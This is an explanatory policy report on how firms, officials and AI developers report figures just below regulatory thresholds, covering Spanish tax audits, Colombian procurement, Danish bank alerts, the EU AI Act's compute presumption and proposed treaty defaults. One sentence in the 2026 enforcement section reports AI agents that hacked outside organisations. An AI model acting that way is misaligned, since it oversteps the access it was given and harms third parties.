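In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor companies with annual revenue above about €6 million. Companies on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and reporting rules, but the unit has more auditors per company, and they are better qualified on average. Crossing the threshold therefore mainly raises a company's chance of being caught if it misreports.

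In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) used about 286,000 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found that companies cluster just below the threshold to avoid this scrutiny. In their online appendix (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2017), they estimate that the average reduction in reported revenue was €121,000, or 2 percent of revenue. Other reasonable choices of curve and bins give between €106,000 and €151,000. Among only the companies that responded, the average reduction was at least €382,000.

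A company can stay below €6 million by selling less (a real response) or by hiding some of its sales (a reporting response), and the cluster looks the same either way. In an earlier version of the study, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) tried to distinguish the two by comparing companies' reported spending with their reported revenue.

Suppose a company has sales of €6.3 million and spends €4.8 million on materials and €700,000 on wages.

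| What the company does | Reported revenue | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | €6.3 million | 76% | 11% |
| Sells less and cuts spending in proportion | €5.9 million | 76% | 11% |
| Hides €400,000 of sales | €5.9 million | 81% | 12% |
| Hides €400,000 of sales and €150,000 of wages | €5.9 million | 81% | 9% |

Companies that hide only sales raise both shares, but hiding wages as well, to avoid payroll tax, lowers the wage share. If companies actually cut production to stay below the threshold, both shares would be unusually low just below it, because those companies would be more efficient than the naturally smaller ones beside them.

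In the Spanish data, materials made up almost 80 percent of revenue just below the threshold and 78 percent just above it, while wages made up 10 percent below and 11 percent above. This pattern fits the last row of the table, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that a real response alone cannot explain it.

Another possible explanation is that a company with many employees may find it harder to hide sales, because more people know about them. Companies that bunch would then have low wage bills even if they reported wages honestly. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reply that companies in sectors with larger workforces do not bunch less, but they have only 16 sectors to compare. The test also misses companies that split into several legal entities, a practice the Spanish tax agency has documented. Each entity can file accurate accounts even though the business as a whole is as large as before.

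The threshold probably still improved tax reporting overall. Reported taxable profit was about 5 percent of revenue below the threshold and 6 percent above it, and the difference also appeared among companies far from the threshold, which had no reason to bunch. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that about 250 companies bunched each year, while the unit monitored roughly 30,000.

### Colombian contracts below the legal limits

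Colombian officials must estimate a purchase's value before they invite bids, and the estimate helps determine which procedure they must use. Below a small-purchase limit, they can invite offers for five days and take the lowest price. Above a second limit, ten times as high, many purchases need a full public tender. For the agencies with the smallest budgets, the limits in 2024 were 36.4 million pesos (about $9,000) and 364 million pesos.

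Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, examined about 512,000 purchases from 2015 to 2026.

| | Small-purchase limit | Tender limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excess purchases just below the limit | 49,631 | 3,157 |
| Excess as a share of all purchases in the last 5 percent below it | 86% | 63% |
| Share of the excess matched by missing purchases up to 1.5 times the limit | 31% | 80% |
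| Average bidders for bunched purchases | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Average bidders just above the limit | 3.3 | 7.0 |

Rounding cannot explain these clusters. The law sets the limits as multiples of the minimum wage, so they rise every January, and the clusters moved with them instead of staying at the same round numbers. The researchers found no excess just below the previous year's limits. They also found none just below the tender limit among consulting contracts, which follow a separate procedure whatever their value.

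Some other procedures without a limit did have small clusters, perhaps because officials used the limit as a convenient budget figure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño think this could account for about a tenth of the excess. Most of their data rely on agencies' own declarations of which limits apply to them. The clusters remained in a smaller sample based on official budgets, but were about a third smaller relative to the expected counts.

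An estimated value is easier to adjust than a company's revenue because it is a forecast. Revenue is the total of past sales, and many customers have their own records of them. An official who expects to pay 38 million pesos can rely on an optimistic quotation and write down 36 million, and it would be hard to prove that the estimate was dishonest at the time.

The official can also correct the figure later, because Colombian law allows buyers to increase a contract by up to half after awarding it. About 46 percent of the purchases bunched below the tender limit eventually exceeded it. This suggests that some estimates were too low, but contract increases are common on both sides of the limit. About 49 percent of bunched contracts grew, compared with 44 percent of those just above the limit, a difference that could be due to chance.

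Some of the bunching may reflect real changes in what agencies buy. An agency that needs 40 computers may buy 35 to avoid a slower procedure. At the tender limit, most of the excess seems to come from purchases that would otherwise have been somewhat above it, which is consistent with either smaller orders or lower estimates. At the small-purchase limit, less than a third of the excess seems to come from such purchases. The researchers found that splitting large purchases into several small ones explained little of the excess. Officials may also have used the small-purchase procedure in place of another, such as awarding a contract directly to one supplier.

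Purchases bunched below the tender limit attracted half as many bidders as those just above it, but almost as many as ordinary purchases of the same value. The weaker competition therefore seems to come with the simpler procedure used below the limit. By bunching purchases there, officials use this procedure where they would otherwise have held a tender.

### Secret thresholds at a Danish bank

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Criminals responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, known as smurfing, which Congress outlawed in 1986. Banks also set their own confidential thresholds, above which their software flags a transaction for review. A criminal can stay just below one of these only by finding out what it is.

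In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) looked for bunching below two such thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They found no evidence of it in roughly 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. For the larger group, their highest estimate of the share of transactions manipulated was 0.12 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero.

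Smurfing was added to simulated data to test how much of it the method could detect. The method always detected it when 0.5 percent of transactions were split. When 0.1 percent were split, the method missed it in the smaller group and detected it in two of three versions of the test in the larger one.

The method may be less sensitive on real data than on simulated data. For the smaller group, estimates based on the real threshold were as low as −3.2 percent, while estimates from simulated data without smurfing never fell below −0.5 percent. The curve evidently fitted the real transactions less well, so the method could have missed a small cluster.

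The bank later dropped the threshold for this smaller group, so any criminals who had been staying below it no longer had a reason to. As a second check, Jensen and colleagues compared transactions from the month before the change with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference. But they compared the whole range of transactions, so this test could also have missed a small cluster.

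One would expect these results if the thresholds had stayed secret, but also if few of the bank's clients were laundering money, or if the launderers kept their transactions far below any likely threshold. Jensen and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that a criminal who knew the threshold would make transactions close to it.

A regulator has to publish the revenue or contract value that triggers a legal duty, because companies need to know whether the duty applies to them. It can still keep secret which reports it will check. For example, it could review every report within 15 percent of the public threshold without disclosing that range, so a company just below the threshold would not know how far to lower its figure to avoid a review.

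### Why some thresholds attract more bunching

A small jump in the burden may not be worth avoiding. During the years of the Spanish study, companies below a separate revenue threshold paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but only on the first €90,000 of profit, and later on the first €120,000, so the lower rate saved them at most about €6,000 a year. According to Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, companies bunched below this threshold only in 2004, when it coincided with the threshold for closer monitoring.

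Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found 1,017 excess tenders below one of Chile's procurement thresholds, and none after the government abolished that threshold in 2024. At the lowest threshold they studied in each country, Chilean officials bunched much less than Colombian ones, possibly because small purchases in Chile still required a tender, so staying below the threshold saved officials less work.

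The ease of adjusting a figure probably matters too. The Spanish and Colombian studies both used bins equal to 1 percent of the threshold, so their results are roughly comparable. The excess was worth about 2 bins in Spain, 8 at Colombia's tender limit and 31 at its small-purchase limit. The larger excesses in Colombia are consistent with forecasts being easier to adjust than sales totals, although the burdens people were avoiding also differed.

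People can adjust dates as well as amounts. Colombia bans most direct contracts for about four months before a presidential election. In the two weeks before the ban, agencies signed about three times as many direct contracts as in the same weeks of other years.

Independent records of sales may discourage companies from hiding revenue, but they also give dishonest companies more reason to stay below the threshold. In Spain, the average response was €203,000 in specialised construction, where most customers are other businesses, but only €81,000 in retail. Business customers report their purchases to the tax authority, so auditors can compare the two sides of a sale. Above the threshold, there are more auditors to follow up these records, so a dishonest company is more likely to be caught.

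Better records would therefore reduce bunching only if the authority also used them to check companies below the threshold. If auditors compared customers' records with the accounts of every company reporting between €5 million and €6 million, hiding €400,000 of sales would no longer be a safe way to avoid scrutiny.

### Adding a conservative default

None of these studies tests whether a conservative default increases or reduces bunching. The companies and officials all supplied a figure, and no authority replaced poorly supported figures with less favourable ones. Pakistan's minimum tax comes closer to such a default, but its presumed profit margin applied whether a company's records were good or bad.

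In theory, a conservative default could either shrink or enlarge the cluster of reports just below a threshold. Suppose a company with revenue of €6.3 million could avoid closer monitoring by reporting nothing. If the authority began to presume that companies that don't report are above the threshold, this company might report €5.9 million. The default would then produce another report and enlarge the cluster.

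A default that also applied to figures without good evidence would make bunching harder. For example, Colombia could add 10 percent to any estimate that an official had not backed with independent quotations. To stay below a limit of 36.4 million pesos, an official without quotations would then have to estimate no more than about 33.1 million. An official who expected to pay 35 million would therefore have a good reason to get quotations. Without them, an official who expected to pay 38 million would have to understate the cost by about 4.9 million to stay below the limit, instead of 1.6 million.

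This might only move the cluster down to 33.1 million pesos. The government could find out by introducing the rule at randomly chosen agencies first. If the rule worked, the cluster below 36.4 million would shrink at those agencies without a new one forming below 33.1 million. Researchers would also need to compare the estimates with what the agencies eventually paid, since some officials might get quotations from suppliers willing to quote a low price and raise it later.

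## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and how developers report against it

Like Colombian procurement officials, companies that offer AI models in the European Union estimate a figure themselves, often in advance, and the estimate helps decide which rules apply to them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots. It places extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" because they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

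Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), unless the developer shows otherwise. While the presumption holds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

This presumption makes up for the regulator's missing information about capabilities, but not for a missing compute figure, because the Act does not treat a developer without an acceptable figure as above the threshold.

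### The two-week notification

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve computing power well ahead. They must notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25, and otherwise must keep track of the compute they use during and after training, in case the total passes the threshold later.

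The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer estimated it. If a developer fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer. The extra duties apply from the moment the model qualified, so the developer gains no legal advantage by not notifying. But the Commission first has to find out about the model, and the Act gives it no conservative default figure to apply in the meantime.

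Developers below the threshold do not send a notification, but they generally have to keep technical documentation that includes their training compute and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk, so crossing the threshold increases their burden more than it does for other developers.

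### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not have high-impact capabilities despite the compute used. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, size and training data. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A developer cannot avoid the duties by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting those duties.

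The presumption could therefore work as a penalty default for capabilities, much like Proposition 65's warning requirement. Developers can usually provide the evidence at little extra cost because they run benchmark tests anyway. The cost of disclosing it, *k*, may be higher, although the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

High-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models at the time, so a developer could find it easier to rebut the presumption for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 than in 2024. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments, which weakens the incentive to make them. A developer that wins is released only from that point on, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

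The Commission has had the power to decide such cases since August 2025, but it does not seem to have published any decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have supplied such evidence or how good it was.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission lets developers choose their own method and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (*N*), the time they ran in seconds (*L*), the number of operations each could perform per second at its peak (*H*), and the share of that peak they achieved on average (*U*):

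*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 28 days. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip. The estimate of training compute then depends on utilisation.

| Average utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 35% | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 45% | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP |

A modest disagreement about utilisation is enough to move this model across the threshold.

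The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design. For many large language models, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the model. If the model in the example has 80 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

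The formula works only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts all the parameters, which is well above the threshold, but counting only the active ones gives a more realistic 3.3 × 10^24, well below it.

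As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one (distillation).

Some of these exceptions let developers lower the figure. Suppose the model in the example also needed 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private training data. The total would then be 1.04 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify. If the developer made the data publicly accessible, it would not have to count that compute, and the total for the same model would fall back to 9.6 × 10^24.

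### Who benefits from the 30 percent margin

Under the guidelines, developers may report an estimate if, in their "best judgement", it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Developers must still document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The guidelines do not specifically cover an estimate just below the threshold whose margin of error extends above it. But they tell developers to notify if the *estimated value* meets the threshold, which means the central figure, not the top of the range. The table compares this rule with a conservative one that would use the top of the range.

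| Developer's estimate | Range within 30% | Notify under the guidelines? | Notify under a conservative rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

A developer near the threshold therefore benefits from the margin. A model that actually used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could have an acceptable estimate just below 10^25. Under the conservative rule, any developer with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP would have to notify or produce a more precise figure.

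The threshold in the Act has no margin, and the guidelines are not binding. A developer whose records show 1.2 × 10^25 must therefore notify, even though the guidelines' wording, taken literally, would let it report 9.5 × 10^24, which is accurate to within 30 percent. The 30 percent margin would mainly help a developer that had chosen favourable assumptions and avoided checking them. Sweden's tolerance for emission monitors has the same weakness.

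The 30 percent margin seems too generous once training is over, because the developer then has logs of how many chips it used and for how long, which remove much of the uncertainty that justified the margin. The Commission could keep the margin for forecasts and require a more accurate figure after training, but the guidelines do not make this distinction.

### Modifying a model whose compute is unknown

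Companies often train another developer's model further. If the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model, with the duties that involves. The company knows how much compute it used, but the original developer may have kept its own figure secret.

If the company cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. When the original model poses a systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the amount the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

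Suppose the original is a systemic-risk model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company modifies it with 5 × 10^24.

| What the modifying company knows | Threshold for the modification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original used 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No new duties |
| The original used at least 2 × 10^25 | At least 6.7 × 10^24 | No new duties |
| Nothing about the original's compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | All the systemic-risk duties |

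The substitute is a conservative default. The true threshold for a model with systemic risk is almost always higher than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a stricter rule than one that does. The exception is a model that the Commission designated as having systemic risk even though it used less than 10^25 FLOP. The gap can be much wider for models without systemic risk. If the original used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true threshold is 90 times the substitute. The duties for these models are lighter, however, and cover only the modification.

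The rule puts the burden of a missing compute figure on the modifying company, which did not create the gap. The original developer holds the data and loses nothing by withholding it, so the rule gives it no reason to disclose the figure. The rule does give the modifying company a reason to make its own estimate. In the example, the company needs only to show that the original model used at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and published parameter and token counts might be enough evidence.

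The company could also ask the original developer for the figure, as European importers ask foreign steelmakers for emissions data. If enough customers asked, a developer might disclose it to win business. But a customer has little bargaining power when only a few developers make models good enough for its purpose.

The Commission may already have the missing figure, because the developer of a systemic-risk model has to include it in the notification. It could tell the modifying company whether the modification exceeds a third of the original model's training compute without revealing the figure. The guidelines don't provide for this, perhaps because, as the Commission acknowledges, few modifications may currently meet the criterion. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

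The guidelines also leave a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. A developer that builds on existing model weights has to add the compute used to train them to its own total. A company that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would have a total of 1.3 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. If it did not know the original figure, it could not calculate the total, and the Commission provides a substitute only for the one-third test.

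### California and New York

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with 40 percent utilisation, reaching the EU threshold would take about 7 million H100 chip-hours, and reaching 10^26 would take 70 million. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $14 million and $140 million.

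California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major modification by the developer. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

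In both states, the threshold helps define a covered model rather than creating a presumption about what the model can do. A developer cannot avoid coverage by showing that a model above 10^26 performs poorly, so the threshold gives developers no reason to supply evidence about capabilities.

Neither law appears to require developers to send the state a compute figure, and neither appears to supply a substitute if the figure is missing. A developer decides for itself whether the law covers its model. If the state disagreed, it would have to prove that the model had crossed the threshold, probably with the developer's own records. A developer with poor records would therefore be better off than under a conservative default.

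The state thresholds also leave developers more discretion over how to count compute. For example, California's definition has no equivalent of the Commission's instructions on synthetic data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some models distilled from a model above the threshold, even if they used much less compute themselves. But the EU's method doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, so a developer can stay below 10^25 by distilling.

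### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the changes did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without amending the whole Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory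 threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

A company that expects the threshold to rise may prefer to stay below 10^25 for a year rather than train a model slightly above it now. It may also put off investing in compliance.

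The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected developers to have checked whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria, and it asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties.

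The most prominent cases so far are about dangerous behaviour. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No public case seems to involve a wrong or missing compute figure.

Such a case would need technical staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. They may be enough to check a few large developers closely, but a company whose model is slightly below 10^25 FLOP has less reason to expect an audit. In the reporting condition, *p* is probably lowest for the companies with the most to gain from a favourable estimate.

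The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to confidentiality. It is unclear whether a list is available yet. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission would not even say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were on offer in the EU.

### Do developers report just below the thresholds?

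Public evidence doesn't show whether the EU AI Act's compute presumption makes developers report better data. Developers' disclosure practices differ widely. Meta reported in 2024 that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, while OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its 2023 report on the model. There does not seem to be a reliable measure of what share of developers disclose their figures, or of whether that share has changed since the EU rules took effect.

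When developers don't disclose training compute, researchers estimate it from chips, training time, model size or performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps the best-known database, but secondhand reports disagree on how many models it counts above 10^25 FLOP. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives 12 in April 2026, while Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives more than 30 a month later. Epoch had already counted more than 30 by mid-2025, so the figure of 12 is probably wrong or based on a narrower definition.

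Even a correct count would not be enough to detect bunching, which also requires the number of models just below the threshold. If 60 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, only one or two would normally fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. Four or more could still fall there by chance about one time in 20. The Spanish study of company revenues had thousands of times as many reports to work with.

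That calculation assumes every figure is exact. An outside estimate for a secretive developer can easily be off by a factor of two, so estimates for models clustered at 9.5 × 10^24 could fall anywhere from about 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but their discretion over what to count could hide a cluster or create one.

There are still reasons to expect some bunching at 10^25. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut training by a tenth, save money and avoid the extra duties, probably with only a small loss of performance. The developer would actually have used less compute, so its report would be accurate. Others could report a figure below the threshold by counting favourably. In the example with 60 models, three or four would have a true figure between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, where the error margin could allow them to do this.

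The leading developers have little to gain from limiting compute to stay below the EU threshold, because their newest models are probably far above it. Smaller companies and developers of open-source models are more likely to be close. More of the largest companies might be near California's threshold of 10^26, but a company competing to build the best model may be unwilling to use less compute just to avoid the state's duties. A developer may also stay below either threshold for ordinary reasons, such as a limited budget or a wish to keep the model cheap to run.

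The notifications will not answer the question, because they come only from developers above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could learn more by using its power to request documentation from developers whose training compute is near the threshold, for example between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and comparing their stated figures with chip logs. If it raises the threshold, researchers could also check whether any cluster of reported figures below 10^25 disappears and a new one forms below the new threshold, as happened with Colombian contracts.

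## A conservative default for training compute under a treaty

The EU, California and New York each regulate developers directly. Several researchers and campaign groups have instead proposed treaties in which countries would limit training compute and be responsible for the developers on their territory. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The limit for further training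 of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same figures for the current draft.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), also has two thresholds. It would ban training any model above a "Moratorium Threshold" and require governments to regulate models above a lower "Danger Threshold". The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals with thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25, and notes that people disagree about whether to count compute used after the main training run.

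### How the drafts treat missing or disputed records

Scher and colleagues' draft deals with missing information mainly by withholding permission for the training run, and it provides no substitute compute figure. A country must report a run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. If the treaty's technical body cannot see enough of the data, it may refuse the run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run in writing.

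Other parts of the draft also resolve doubts against the country. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Chips can calculate in number formats of different precision, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

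The harshest rule requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This is a penalty default, although it doesn't assign a number. It gives even owners far below the training limits a strong reason to accept monitoring, because they would otherwise lose the use of their chips. But the rule can draw out information only if monitoring works. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post, David (in Somerville) (2026) reports that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

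A country accused of breaking the agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The complaint can then go to an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so a finding against either country would seem to need that country's consent. A default figure that applied automatically would avoid this problem if the countries had agreed in advance how to calculate it.

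AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a US-China deal to delay superintelligence, has a similar gap. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan details how to make compute visible to governments but has no actual decision procedures.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and five include a way to audit declared runs, by repeating part of the work or with cryptographic proofs. The paper lists no policy of substituting a figure for missing training compute.

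### A default based on the Kyoto adjustments

A treaty could borrow the Kyoto method. Suppose extra duties apply above 10^25 FLOP and a developer cannot document how much compute it used. Reviewers would estimate the amount from the available evidence, such as chip counts and electricity bills, and multiply their estimate by a conservativeness factor. The developer could replace the result at any time with verified logs of its chip use.

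The highest Kyoto factor was 1.37, for the most uncertain sources. If the estimate is uncertain by only 30 percent, the formula gives just over 1.09. For now, the table covers only the case where the reviewers' estimate is exactly right.

| True training compute | Default with factor 1.37 | Default with factor 1.09 | Do verified logs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 | No |
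| 8 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 | Only with factor 1.37 |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.30 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.64 × 10^25 | 1.31 × 10^25 | No |

With a factor of 1.37, only developers between about 7.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP gain from proving their figure. With a factor of 1.09, the range starts at about 9.1 × 10^24. Developers below this range stay under the threshold even with the default applied, and those above 10^25 have the extra duties whether or not their figure is accurate.

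These bands are narrow. Of the 60 evenly spread models in the earlier example, about four would fall in the wider band and one in the narrower. Frontier developers would also pass through the bands quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A developer whose training compute grew at that rate would go from 7.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 in less than three months.

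A higher factor would widen the band. The factor would have to be 2 to reach developers at 5 × 10^24, and 10 to reach those at 10^24. Reviewers would struggle to defend a default ten times their own estimate.

### When the estimate is wrong

In practice, reviewers will sometimes estimate too high and sometimes too low. The next table shows the chance that the default puts a developer above 10^25 if errors in either direction are equally likely and are as large as the factor allows for.

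| True training compute | Very uncertain estimate (factor 1.37) | Estimate uncertain by 30% (factor 1.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 58% | 16% |
| 10^25 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 98% | Almost 100% |

Rough estimates blur the edges of the band. A developer at 5 × 10^24 has some reason to keep logs, because it has a one in five chance of needing them. But a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 has a 14 percent chance of avoiding the duties by staying silent, compared with 2 percent when the estimate is better. It can also wait to see the reviewers' figure before deciding whether to produce its logs. A register of chips or access to power records would make the estimates more accurate, and would probably do more to identify developers above the threshold than raising the factor would.

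### A charge on every unit

The default would lead developers to disclose more information if they paid for each unit of compute, as Swedish boiler operators do for nitrogen oxides. The table compares such a charge with the extra duties. It again assumes accurate estimates and a factor of 1.37, and it uses invented costs of $5 million for the duties and $1 million for verified logs, and a charge of $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP.

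| True training compute | Net gain from logs with a threshold | Net gain from logs with a charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | −$1.0 million | −$0.3 million |
| 8 × 10^24 | +$4.0 million | +$2.0 million |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | −$1.0 million | +$3.4 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | −$1.0 million | +$17.5 million |

With the charge, every developer above about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP gains from keeping logs. The largest developers gain most, because the default and the overcharge both rise with each developer's own compute. In the groundwater example, the default was the same for every well, so the heaviest users did not report.

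None of the policies Koopmanschap and Barten compare is a charge on compute. The closest recent idea is a limit on how companies divide their computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log everything their chips do and regularly publish the shares that go to research, customers and other uses. The text version (Larsen and Dean) discusses a 15 percent cap on the share used to make AI more capable.

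Suppose a treaty caps a certain kind of research at 15 percent of a company's computing. A company logs 12 percent as that research but can't account for another 5 percent. If the rules counted the unaccounted computing as capped research, the company would be at 17 percent and over the cap. It could get back within the cap by showing that at least 2 of the 5 points went to something else. Any company that wanted to do as much of this research as the cap allowed would have a reason to account for all its computing.

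In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest a similar bias for work that is hard to classify. They consider it much more acceptable to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that speeds up AI progress.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the default factor of 1.37 would put above the 10^25 threshold. At the costs above, if the developer keeps verified logs, as the default is meant to encourage, it spends $1 million and avoids $5 million of duties.

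The developer could also make the run 10 percent smaller. At 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP the default is 9.9 × 10^24, so the developer avoids the duties without any logs. The smaller run would also save about $1.1 million in computing, at the $2 per chip-hour used in the California example. If the smaller model is almost as useful, shrinking the run is cheaper than keeping records, and the reviewers learn nothing new.

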